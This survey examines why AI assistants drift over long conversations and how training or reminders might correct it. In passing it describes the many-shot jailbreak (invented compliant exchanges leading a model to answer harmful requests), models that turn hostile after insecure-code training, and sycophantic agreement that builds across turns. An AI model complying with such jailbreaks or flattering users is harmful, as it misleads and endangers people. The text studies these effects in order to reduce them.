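A model that has learned to copy many different writers is more likely to err after an error, because the text so far suggests a careless writer. Marks and colleagues, three researchers at Anthropic, apply this idea to assistants in what they call the persona selection model:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.
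2. Later training uses example replies to narrow down the assistant's character. Each example makes the characters who would have given that reply more likely and the others less likely.
3. The result is still a range of possible assistants, and the conversation narrows it further.

Words like "evidence" and "belief" describe the calculation here. The model doesn't have to reason about who it is.

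Marks and colleagues give the example of the many-shot jailbreak, in which a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the assistant complies with harmful requests. The model then often complies with a real harmful request. Their explanation is that the invented exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

Training experiments also provide evidence. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for can start to express a wish to harm people. This mostly doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for the same insecure code. The request makes writing it a sign of obedience rather than of malice or incompetence.

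A similar experiment could separate this explanation from compounding error within a conversation. The assistant would give the same wrong answer in two conversations, once because the user asked for a wrong answer to use in a quiz, and once in reply to a sincere question. Later answers should get worse equally in both conversations if wrong text does harm merely by being in the context, but mainly in the second if the harm comes from what the text implies about the assistant.

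The persona selection model is loose, which can make it hard to test. Assistants sometimes contradict themselves in ways that no plausible character would, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 is 8 and then agreed in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues suggest that Haiku was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. This may be true, but an explanation that allows for failed portrayals can fit almost any behaviour. They say they are unsure how complete the persona selection model is.

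### How modest evidence can flip the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a more precise account based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. For two possible characters, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the first character / chance under the second)

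Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than reckless, and that each turn contains something 1.5 times as likely if the assistant is reckless, such as a joke about a safety rule. No single turn would be alarming by itself. If the turns are independent evidence, the odds that the assistant is reckless are 0.001 × 1.5ⁿ after n turns.

| Turns | Odds, reckless to careful | Probability of reckless |
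|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 132 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1 to 17 | 5% |
| 15 | 1 to 2.3 | 30% |
| 20 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 25 | 25 to 1 | 96% |

Each turn provides equally strong evidence, but the probability barely changes for ten turns and then rises from 5 to 77 per cent over the next ten. A user would see a seemingly stable assistant change quite suddenly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this idea by giving Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way. Its behaviour followed the same kind of S-shaped curve, but each additional example counted for less than the one before. They describe the logarithm of the odds after N examples as

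log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly additional examples lose force. In the example above, α is 0 and the odds become even after about 17 turns. If α were 0.3, they would become even after about 57.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in settings the researchers had left out when fitting it. But those settings differed in how strongly the researchers had altered the model's activations, so the correlation mostly doesn't measure how well the formula would predict a new persona. All the examples also pointed in the same direction, unlike those in a real conversation.

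The average error rate follows an S-shape under Bayesian updating, rising fastest in the middle, but under compounding error without recovery it rises fastest at the start. Distinguishing the two would take repeated runs of the same conversation.

When a model updates only on its own replies, its average behaviour over many conversations doesn't change, as in the example of careful and careless writers. A steady shift in that average needs another cause, such as a user whose messages keep favouring the same kind of reply.

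The Bayesian account also implies that earlier turns keep their influence, so after 25 turns of evidence for a reckless character, one practical question should not restore the careful one. This fits poorly with the finding of Lu and colleagues that an assistant's position depends mostly on the latest user message.

### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a more basic problem with learning to act from recordings. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

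The model can learn to predict these recordings perfectly. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model gives that box a probability of one, which is correct because the expert never opens the wrong box.

When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. It then applies the rule it learned from the recordings and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. The error arises because the rule was correct for boxes the expert had chosen, and the model applied it to its own guess.

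Let θ be the unknown fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. A model that treats its own action like the expert's calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues show that the middle factor should be left out when the model chose the action itself:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the model treats the action a as its own intervention, so it does not use the action as evidence about the situation beforehand. It can still learn from the action's consequences.

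The mistaken rule also makes a guess hard to correct. Suppose an assistant learned from doctors who had examined their patients and were right 99 per cent of the time. The assistant can't examine anyone, and two illnesses seem equally likely, so it names one at random. The patient then mentions a symptom that is four times as likely with the other illness. The probability that the guess was right should fall from 50 to 20 per cent. If the assistant treats its own answer as a doctor's, it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the guess was right. The new symptom lowers those odds to about 25 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent.

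Ordinary compounding error involves unfamiliar situations, so training on more recordings should help. In this case the conversation may look entirely familiar, because the recordings contain many confident diagnoses followed by questions. Training on more recordings would only strengthen the assistant's tendency to treat such diagnoses as reliable.

The problem disappears if the model can see everything that the expert knew. It should therefore be worst when the user reveals the facts gradually and the model guesses early. This fits the experiments in which models identified things in a video from successive clues. But the argument is theoretical and concerns a model that only imitates. Planting a wrong guess in that video task reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy only a little, so some trained assistants can evidently discount their earlier answers.

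### Users who persuade

Users can also change an assistant's behaviour by arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them discuss each one with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7 per cent when the other model focused on persuading it with information.

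Models tend to disagree on these questions, so the results provide little evidence about firmer positions. Some of the changes may also be random, because a model with no settled view can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Geng and colleagues also had models choose actions that implied a position, such as using a particular software tool for a task. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 per cent of cases after the debates. In tests with two to ten rounds of persuasion, stated positions mostly changed early, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation continued. An assistant's actions may therefore keep drifting after its stated opinions have settled.

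When a user presents a good argument and the assistant accepts it, the user intended the change, so it isn't drift in the sense of an unrequested change. A change in a model's opinions is more worrying when it comes from something the model read for another purpose. Geng and colleagues had models read books and other texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, with no instruction to change their views. Grok 4 then changed its position on 27.2 per cent of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. The models had made no earlier mistakes, so compounding error can't explain these changes.

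Length does not fully explain the drift either. In a smaller test, reading more of the conservative texts generally produced a larger shift, but any shift from the progressive texts tended to appear early. If only the number of tokens mattered, the two kinds of text should have had similar effects.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Researchers usually trace it to training on human preferences, since people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that the accuracy lost to sycophancy builds up over several turns.

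Agreeing with a user can lead to drift in at least two ways. The user may follow each agreement with a bolder claim, which is harder for the assistant to handle well. Each agreement also stays in the context as evidence that this assistant tends to agree, so the model's earlier replies contribute to the drift, much as in self-conditioning.

The direction of drift can help distinguish the user's influence from compounding error. If two users argue for opposite conclusions, a sycophantic assistant should drift towards each user's conclusion. Compounding error predicts more mistakes in both conversations, but not that they will favour the user's side. A further test would keep the user's messages fixed and replace each of the assistant's earlier agreements with a polite correction. If the assistant still agrees with the user at the end, the user's messages are probably enough to cause the drift.

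### Attractor states

An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, published in June 2026, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Each debate was between two copies of one language model or between two different models.

The researchers turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of a model began in roughly the same region of this space, but each model's debates then moved toward a different region. This also happened when the copies had no assigned side, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

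One of the study's measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation and the measure is always above 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. Two models with equal spread whose final replies overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The study's repeated runs are more convincing evidence.

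When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average only 27 per cent of the way from where it ended up when debating itself to where its partner ended up when debating itself. Its partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 per cent of the way, but the published pairs include only one partner for it, another OpenAI model.

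The models did not become steadily more extreme. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposition. In the mixed debates, some models moved towards neutral positions and some GPT models told to oppose the proposition came to support it, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout.

Anthropic saw a more dramatic case when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. *Attractor States* recounts that in more than 90 per cent of these conversations, the copies went from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy slightly amplified the other's positive tone. If the tone grew 10 per cent stronger with each reply, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies, although each reply would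 differ little from the one before.

This feedback resembles compounding, since each reply moves the conversation further from where it started, but none of the replies has to be wrong. For example, gratitude is a good response to gratitude, yet a model that gave it every time could still end up somewhere its developer never intended.

Compounding error predicts that repeated conversations will usually end in different places, because mistakes can lead in many directions, whereas an attractor brings conversations to the same region even from different openings. Researchers could also plant a mistake early in a conversation. If the conversation still ends in the usual region, the attractor was stronger than the mistake.

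Attractors may also explain why models that play a character often return to their default style over a long conversation. It is less clear how much we can learn about ordinary use from the debates, because a human user can change the subject, get bored or leave. Nobody was there to interrupt the feedback in the Claude Opus 4 conversations.

### Distribution shift without a first mistake

In the derivation of the quadratic bound, the learner stays in familiar situations until its first mistake. Several of the other causes can make a conversation unfamiliar before the assistant makes a mistake, and some can cause drift even in a familiar conversation.

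| Cause | Is it a distribution shift? | Does it need a first mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | Yes, if training conversations were shorter | No |
| Attention decay | Not in itself | No |
| Inference about character | Only if the conversation is unusual | No |
| Treating a guess as evidence | The text may be familiar, but a different process produced it | No, but it does harm when the guess is wrong |
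| Persuasion by the user | Yes, if training included few such users | No |
| Sycophancy | Not if training rewarded it | No |
| Attractor states | Often, and the model's own replies help to cause it | No |

Li and colleagues think instruction drift occurs mainly because models are trained to continue text or write single replies but are then used for open-ended conversations. If they are right, training on suitable conversations might reduce this drift. Such training would not necessarily reduce sycophancy, because an assistant that learned to please its raters will keep pleasing users even in situations like those it was trained on.

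The error rate ε in the bound averages over all the turns in the expert's recordings, so it can hide some of these effects. Researchers could instead measure the error rate at each turn, using long recorded conversations in which every earlier reply is good. If the rate is higher at turn 60 than at turn 5, and the requests are equally hard, the model is drifting even though the conversation contains no earlier mistakes. The test would still miss the effect of users who behave unlike anyone in the recordings.

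## Can training on the model's own conversations correct drift?

If an assistant drifts because its training conversations don't resemble its real ones, its developers could train it on more realistic conversations. They would have to decide who writes the earlier replies in them. Off-policy training uses situations that another policy produced, such as conversations in which an expert wrote every reply, while on-policy training uses situations that the learner's own behaviour produces, including its mistakes.

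### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed an on-policy method for imitation learning in 2011. It is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
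4. Add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In a variant, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2, but fewer with each round. This keeps a poor early policy from visiting many states that a better one would never reach.

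In the household budget example, the expert would read the conversation with the wrong rent still in it and write a next reply that corrects the figure. This gives the learner examples of correcting earlier mistakes, which recordings of excellent replies lack.

DAgger's guarantee comes from the second bound of Ross and colleagues, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′. Here ε′ is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, which behaviour cloning does nothing to control. The argument has three steps:

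1. Measure each round's policy on the states that it reached itself, and average these error rates over N rounds. Because each policy trains on everything collected so far, the average is at most ε_N + γ_N. Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected states, and γ_N is a gap that shrinks with more rounds.
2. At least one of the policies is no worse than the average. If ten rounds average 3 per cent errors, for example, at least one of the ten policies makes errors in 3 per cent or less of its own states. That policy has an ε′ of at most ε_N + γ_N.
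3. Putting this into the bound gives an extra cost of at most uTε_N + uTγ_N. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the second term is no more than a constant.

The total then grows in proportion to T, provided that u stays small and some policy can copy the expert well in all the collected states. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The first step also requires the loss to be strongly convex, which it generally isn't for large neural networks. DAgger is therefore well motivated for language models but has no strict guarantee.

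### What a label costs

Foster and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, no method can do better than behaviour cloning for a given number of complete demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, instead measure the expert's work by the number of states labelled. In their version of DAgger, the learner performs the whole task, but the expert labels only one randomly chosen state from each attempt.

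With N labels, the learner's loss is at most of order uTd/N, where d is again the logarithm of the number of policies it can choose from. If one label costs C times as much as one step of a recording, spending the same money on recordings gives behaviour cloning a bound of order RTd/(CN), where R is the largest possible total loss on the task. Asking the expert for labels has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/u.

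Suppose a conversation has 100 turns, each bad reply adds 1 to the loss, and an expert could repair any mistake at the next turn. Then R is 100 and u is 1, so asking the expert can still be worthwhile when each label takes many times as much effort as a recorded turn. This matters in long conversations, where a person may have to read sixty turns before writing one reply. If a single mistake can ruin the whole conversation, u is close to R and the advantage of asking disappears.

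Li and Zhang assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that the learner can represent the expert exactly. They also compare their method's guarantee with that of behaviour cloning, which may do better in practice than its guarantee. But in tests with simulated robots, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks using half as many labels.

### Who writes the history and who supplies the target

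The language-model versions of these methods differ in where the earlier text comes from and what the learner trains towards.

| Method | Who writes the earlier text | What the learner trains towards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert's next action |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Expert's probabilities for each token |
| On-policy expert corrections | Learner at first, then expert | Expert's actions after it takes over |
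| Teacher-interleaved rollouts | Learner and expert, mixed | Expert's action at every step |
| Self-distillation | Usually learner | Probabilities from the same model with a better context |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Its own text, weighted by a score |

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a text and the expert, usually a stronger model, scores every token. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

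L(θ) = E[ Σ log( π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_E(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a text that the learner π_θ wrote, π_E is the expert, and the sum runs over the tokens. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert would have given it 0.01, that token adds log 50, or about 3.9. If both gave it 0.5, it adds nothing. The average of this sum over the learner's texts is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Dongre and colleagues used to track drift. Researchers call this direction the reverse divergence because it averages over the learner's text, while the forward divergence averages over the expert's.

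In practice, training adjusts the token probabilities at each position while holding the sampled text fixed. So it corrects the model's next token in a bad context without accounting for how an earlier token led to that context.

Reinforcement learning also uses the learner's own text, but a single score for a whole attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but it needs the expert's probabilities, which developers cannot get from many commercial models. Methods in which the expert writes replies need only its text.

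### Expert corrections in coding

Most tests of these methods use coding assistants, which take dozens of steps, such as opening files, running tests and editing code, to fix one bug. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, first measured the distribution shift in these tasks. They ran the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two models that had learned to imitate it on ten problems, 50 times each. They turned each history into a list of numbers and measured how far the learners' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30, and kept rising more slowly after that.

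Imitation theory warns about this growing shift, although histories can also differ because a learner makes no mistakes but works in a different way.

To correct the shift, the researchers let the learner start each problem and handed over to the expert after a random number of steps, up to 30. In one case, the learner failed to find a bug in 29 steps, and the expert then found and fixed it. They kept the attempts that passed the software's tests and trained the learner only on the expert's steps.

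On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.8 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for an earlier model trained on full demonstrations. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 40.0 and 36.4 per cent.

Both comparisons have problems. The new 7B model was trained on 8,943 examples and the earlier one on 5,016. The earlier 32B model's score of 36.4 per cent comes from the researchers' own rerun, while its published score was 40.2 per cent, slightly above the new model's. In a fairer test with nearly equal numbers of examples, a model trained on 1,922 examples, half corrections and half full demonstrations, solved 23 more problems than one trained on 2,000 full demonstrations.

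The results also depended on filtering. Some successful attempts contained long loops in which a model repeatedly read the same files. These made up less than 4 per cent of the 32B model's examples, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0 to 36.4 per cent. Training on the learner's part of each attempt as well lowered it to 31.8 per cent, almost the same as before the training. So the learner's own text helps as context but can do harm as a training target.

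The method lacks DAgger's guarantee because the expert produces the later states once it takes over. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. A random draw at each step decides whether the learner or the expert acts, and the learner acts more often as training goes on. The expert supplies its own action at every step, even when the learner acts.

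They trained two Qwen3 models with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert and tested them on 466 of the 500 problems:

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Full demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner first, then expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Learner and expert mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

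The mixed method was best for both models, but for the 4B model it led on-policy distillation by only about 18 problems. The reinforcement-learning result is not a fair comparison, because that model trained on 293 tasks while the others had 2,338 available.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from less distribution shift. They had the 4B model work on 100 problems and measured its divergence from the expert in the contexts it reached. With full demonstrations, the divergence fell to about 0.10 early in training but then rose to 0.126. With the mixed method, it stayed near 0.10, so the learner remained closer to the expert in those contexts, which is the aim of DAgger.

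An expert that takes over doesn't have to finish the task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the expert continued the learner's attempts for only a few steps. On a test of answering questions by searching Wikipedia, the gains levelled off after two or three steps. The learner became more accurate than with any of the tested sets of full demonstrations, and running the expert cost an estimated 20 per cent less. On command-line coding tasks, the estimated saving was 83 per cent. Having the expert write a few steps is also more efficient than having it write only one, because it has to read the learner's whole history before it can write anything.

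### When recordings do just as well

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) question how much of the reported gain comes from on-policy training. They trained separate experts from one base model, for example in mathematics and following instructions. They then tried four ways of combining the experts' skills in a fresh copy of the base model: two off-policy methods, on-policy distillation, and a hybrid of the off-policy and on-policy approaches.

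The study tested each method with up to five learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. All four methods reached nearly the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation used 14.8 times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning in one set of tasks and 23.1 times as much in the other. Changing only the learning rate changed ordinary fine-tuning's score by up to 11.3 percentage points.

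Xie and colleagues revisited four published comparisons, tuning both methods and keeping only successful recordings. The advantage of on-policy distillation shrank substantially in all four. The same objection may apply to the results of Li, Qiang and colleagues. They gave the competing methods equal training budgets, but that doesn't ensure that each method had its best learning rate.

The setting probably favoured training on recordings, because an expert built from the same base model is likely to write much like the learner. Its recordings may therefore already resemble the situations the learner reaches. But ordinary fine-tuning also did well with larger experts, recovering more of their gains than on-policy distillation did.

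On-policy training did have one advantage in these experiments, which was that it better preserved performance on tasks outside the training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on those tasks by 3.0 points in one setting and 2.0 in the other. On-policy distillation lowered them by 0.8 points in the first setting and raised them by 0.6 in the second.

### When the expert is a poor guide

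DAgger assumes that the expert can choose the right action in any state the learner reaches. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that an expert model can also struggle in those states, because it has rarely encountered text as faulty as the learner's. They call this reversed exposure bias.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They found that the learner was consistently more confident in its own tokens than the expert was, but a model that samples tokens from its own probabilities will on average give them a higher log-probability than any different model does, however good that other model is. The expert may also be right to give a bad step a low probability. A better sign of trouble is that as the text got longer, the expert's probabilities after the learner's text differed more from its probabilities after the expert's own text.

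*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tested the expert more directly by having a 4-billion-parameter expert take over the learner's solutions at different points and try to reach the right answer. The longer the learner's part was, the more often the expert failed, until it did little better than the much smaller learner. A wrong start made failure much more likely even when the expert took over straight afterwards, so u in the DAgger bound was not small.

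In training, feedback on only the first 30 per cent of each answer worked about as well as feedback on all of it, while feedback on only the last 30 per cent taught the learner almost nothing. Giving more weight to early tokens raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 6.9 points early in training, but by only 1.7 points at the end.

These tests looked within single answers. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) raises the same concern about tasks with many turns and proposes choosing which turns the expert supervises. If the problem carries over to chat, feedback would be least reliable in the late turns, where drift is usually worst.

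Wang and colleagues correct the learner's mistakes by backtracking. When the expert assigns too low a probability to a step in the learner's reasoning, their software returns to the last point that still looked sound, and the expert continues from there. The learner then trains on text that contains its own faulty steps followed by the expert's correction. This improved reasoning scores by about 3 per cent on average.

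Long answers can also distort the target of on-policy distillation. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, studied a learner that copies several experts at once. With the forward divergence, the ideal learner averages the experts' probabilities for each complete answer. With the reverse divergence, it multiplies the probabilities, takes a root, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

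Suppose one expert gives the right first token a probability of 0.9 and then knows exactly how to continue. After the wrong first token, it chooses between two tokens at random at each position. A second expert chooses at random throughout. Averaging gives the right first token a probability of 70 per cent, however long the answer is. With the reverse divergence, the odds in its favour are 3 × 2^(−H/2), where H is the number of tokens still to come:

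| Tokens after the first | Probability of the right first token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 9% |

The correct complete answer is still more likely than any single wrong one, but the number of wrong answers grows with length, and together they become more likely than the correct one. For very short answers, the reverse divergence does better than averaging because it keeps more of the confident expert's preference. Di and colleagues suggest this may help explain why on-policy distillation causes less forgetting.

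The problem arises only when there are at least two experts that disagree. With a single expert, the ideal learner is a copy of that expert. But Di and colleagues point out that when training also keeps the learner close to its original behaviour, the original model acts as a second expert.

### Using the same model as the expert

When a user gives the details over several turns, the most direct expert is the model itself. Laban and Hayashi found that models did much better when they got the whole instruction in one message. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses that ability to train the same model to handle instructions spread over several turns.

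The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, so that the model asks for missing facts and waits instead of guessing. In the second stage, the model writes its own earlier replies in each conversation. A frozen copy of the original model receives all the details in one message and writes the final answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each token of that answer closer to the frozen copy's.

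Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.5 per cent on school arithmetic problems when it got all the details in one message and 44.7 per cent when it got them over several turns. After training, it scored 71.7 per cent over several turns. Five models from four families reached between 92 and 100 per cent of their original single-message scores.

Chen and colleagues also tested each part of the method on this model:

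| Training | Accuracy over several turns |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 55.6% |
| Adding the second stage, with earlier replies from a fixed collection | 60.0% |
| Adding the second stage, with the learner's own earlier replies | 71.7% |

The last two rows are good evidence that on-policy histories matter in conversation, because the frozen copy supplied the target in both. But they don't show that the model had learned to recover from mistakes. It had already learned not to guess, so its earlier replies would have contained fewer mistakes.

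The conversations averaged just over five turns and used a cooperative simulated user and about 100 test problems. A larger expert, which also gets lost in these conversations, did not help. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model taught a 3-billion-parameter one in the usual way, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 39.2 to 30.7 per cent.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2026) also trains the middle turns. The learner writes a reply in the ordinary conversation, and a slowly updated copy of the same model scores it, given only the system prompt and the user's messages. The copy isn't given the learner's earlier replies, so it can't build on mistakes in them. For the last turn, it also gets the whole instruction in one piece.

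They first checked that the earlier replies were lowering accuracy. When they deleted those replies and had the untrained Qwen2.5-7B answer again, accuracy rose from 17 to 54 per cent on commands for other software and from 60 to 78 per cent on arithmetic. It rose by about 5 points each on database queries and Python functions.

Training raised the model's average score on split instructions from 52.8 to 66.1 per cent but barely changed its score on complete instructions. With the same number of training steps, ordinary fine-tuning reached 53.0 per cent and the better of two reinforcement-learning methods reached 57.6 per cent. Leaving out the training on middle turns lowered the score by 4.5 points.

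Zheng and colleagues also give less weight to middle turns in which the learner's reply is far from what the copy would have written. This improved the results by 3.4 points, but it means the model learns least from the turns where it has strayed furthest.

Giving the copy more help, such as a correct answer or a record of a successful attempt, does not always improve training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, warn that a copy with extra information can still favour plausible next tokens in an attempt that is going wrong, so they use its feedback only on attempts that score better than average. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the copy a whole successful attempt made training worse, while showing it only the immediate result of each action helped a little. This may be because the successful attempt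 depends on choices that the learner never made.

### Who is the expert at turn 200?

A person could write the reply the assistant should have given at turn 200, but would first have to read the previous 199 turns. A stronger model could read them faster, but it may have drifted too. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert to write the replies, though something still has to judge whether each reply late in the conversation is good. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training one of them to remember them better kept it aligned for longer.

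The same model with a short, clean context could be a cheaper source of corrections. Suppose the system prompt limits every answer to two sentences, but the assistant is writing paragraphs by turn 200. A copy that reads only the system prompt and the latest message would probably keep to the limit, so its answers could be used to train the drifted assistant. This should work for any standing instruction or persona that the model handles well at turn 1.

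The difficulty is deciding what to leave out. In the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, the user's messages contained everything the model needed. In an ordinary chat, a user might write "make the second one cheaper", which means nothing without the assistant's list of suggestions. If the user asked for French at turn 30, a copy that reads only the latest message would switch back to English. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) proposes a version for conversations in which the user keeps or changes an earlier decision. In this version, the expert copy gets one complete, up-to-date request.

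Drift in persona and safety is harder to correct. If a user has talked about suicide at turn 20 and asks about doses of sleeping pills at turn 200, a safe reply depends on the earlier message, so the copy must be given that message. But Lu and colleagues found that emotional messages from users can move a model away from its usual character, so a copy given all of the user's messages may drift in the same direction as the learner. Removing the assistant's replies helps with drift that those replies cause, but much less with drift that the user's messages cause. To correct the drift caused by the user's messages, the copy might need an added reminder of how the assistant should behave, and training would then teach the learner to behave that way without the reminder.

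None of the experiments described here tested this kind of training on persona or on risky requests. Zheng and colleagues used only tasks whose answers software can check. They also caution that a model trained to hold on to a user's requirements over a long conversation might also hold on to harmful aims.

Every on-policy conversation also needs a user. A simulated user can produce 200 turns cheaply, but if it is more patient or more consistent than real people, the model will practise in situations it rarely meets with real users. Companies could instead have an expert write new replies at points in real conversations, as in DAgger. Those conversations are on-policy only for the model that took part in them, so companies would need new ones as training changed the model's behaviour.

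## What works during a conversation, other than ending it sooner?

In a February 2023 blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day for its Bing search chatbot, saying that very long chats could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, the software prompted the user to start again.

Limiting the length of conversations can reduce drift even if nobody knows the cause, because each new conversation starts with a clean context. Suppose an assistant has a 0.1 per cent chance of making its first mistake at each turn and never recovers. In one conversation of 100 turns, it gives 4.9 wrong replies on average. In twenty conversations of five turns, it gives only 0.3 in total, because a mistake can spoil at most five turns. But a limit doesn't prevent problems that start in the first few turns, such as the unreliability that Laban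 and Hayashi found in conversations of only two turns.

Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limits still drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, which also quotes the company's promise to bring back longer chats, starting with 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. The limits later rose to 10 and 120, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*.

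Limiting conversation length mainly hurts people with long tasks. Someone who has spent five turns explaining a tax problem has to explain it again. In a new chat, the assistant also can't see any warning signs from the old one, such as a mention of suicide.

### Reminding the model of its instructions

A reminder repeats an instruction near the end of the context, just before the model's next reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each conversation, a model wrote 14 replies as a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every second reply, four models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few symptoms.

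The researchers tried three kinds of message:

- a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt
- the full description of the persona
- a specific instruction from another model, which compared the student's recent symptoms with those at the first measurement and wrote a correction to suit the conversation

They sent the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points. The ranges in the table cover both timings. The specific instructions always depended on the score.

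| Message | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full description | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Specific instruction | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column leaves out the period before the second measurement, when no message could have had an effect. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the decline by about 61 per cent. Roughly 6 of the 7.7 points still lost were lost before the second measurement, so starting the corrections sooner might help.

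Sending messages when the score changed worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule, and it took more messages (a median of four or five, compared with three). By the time the score had moved far enough to trigger a message, the model had already drifted.

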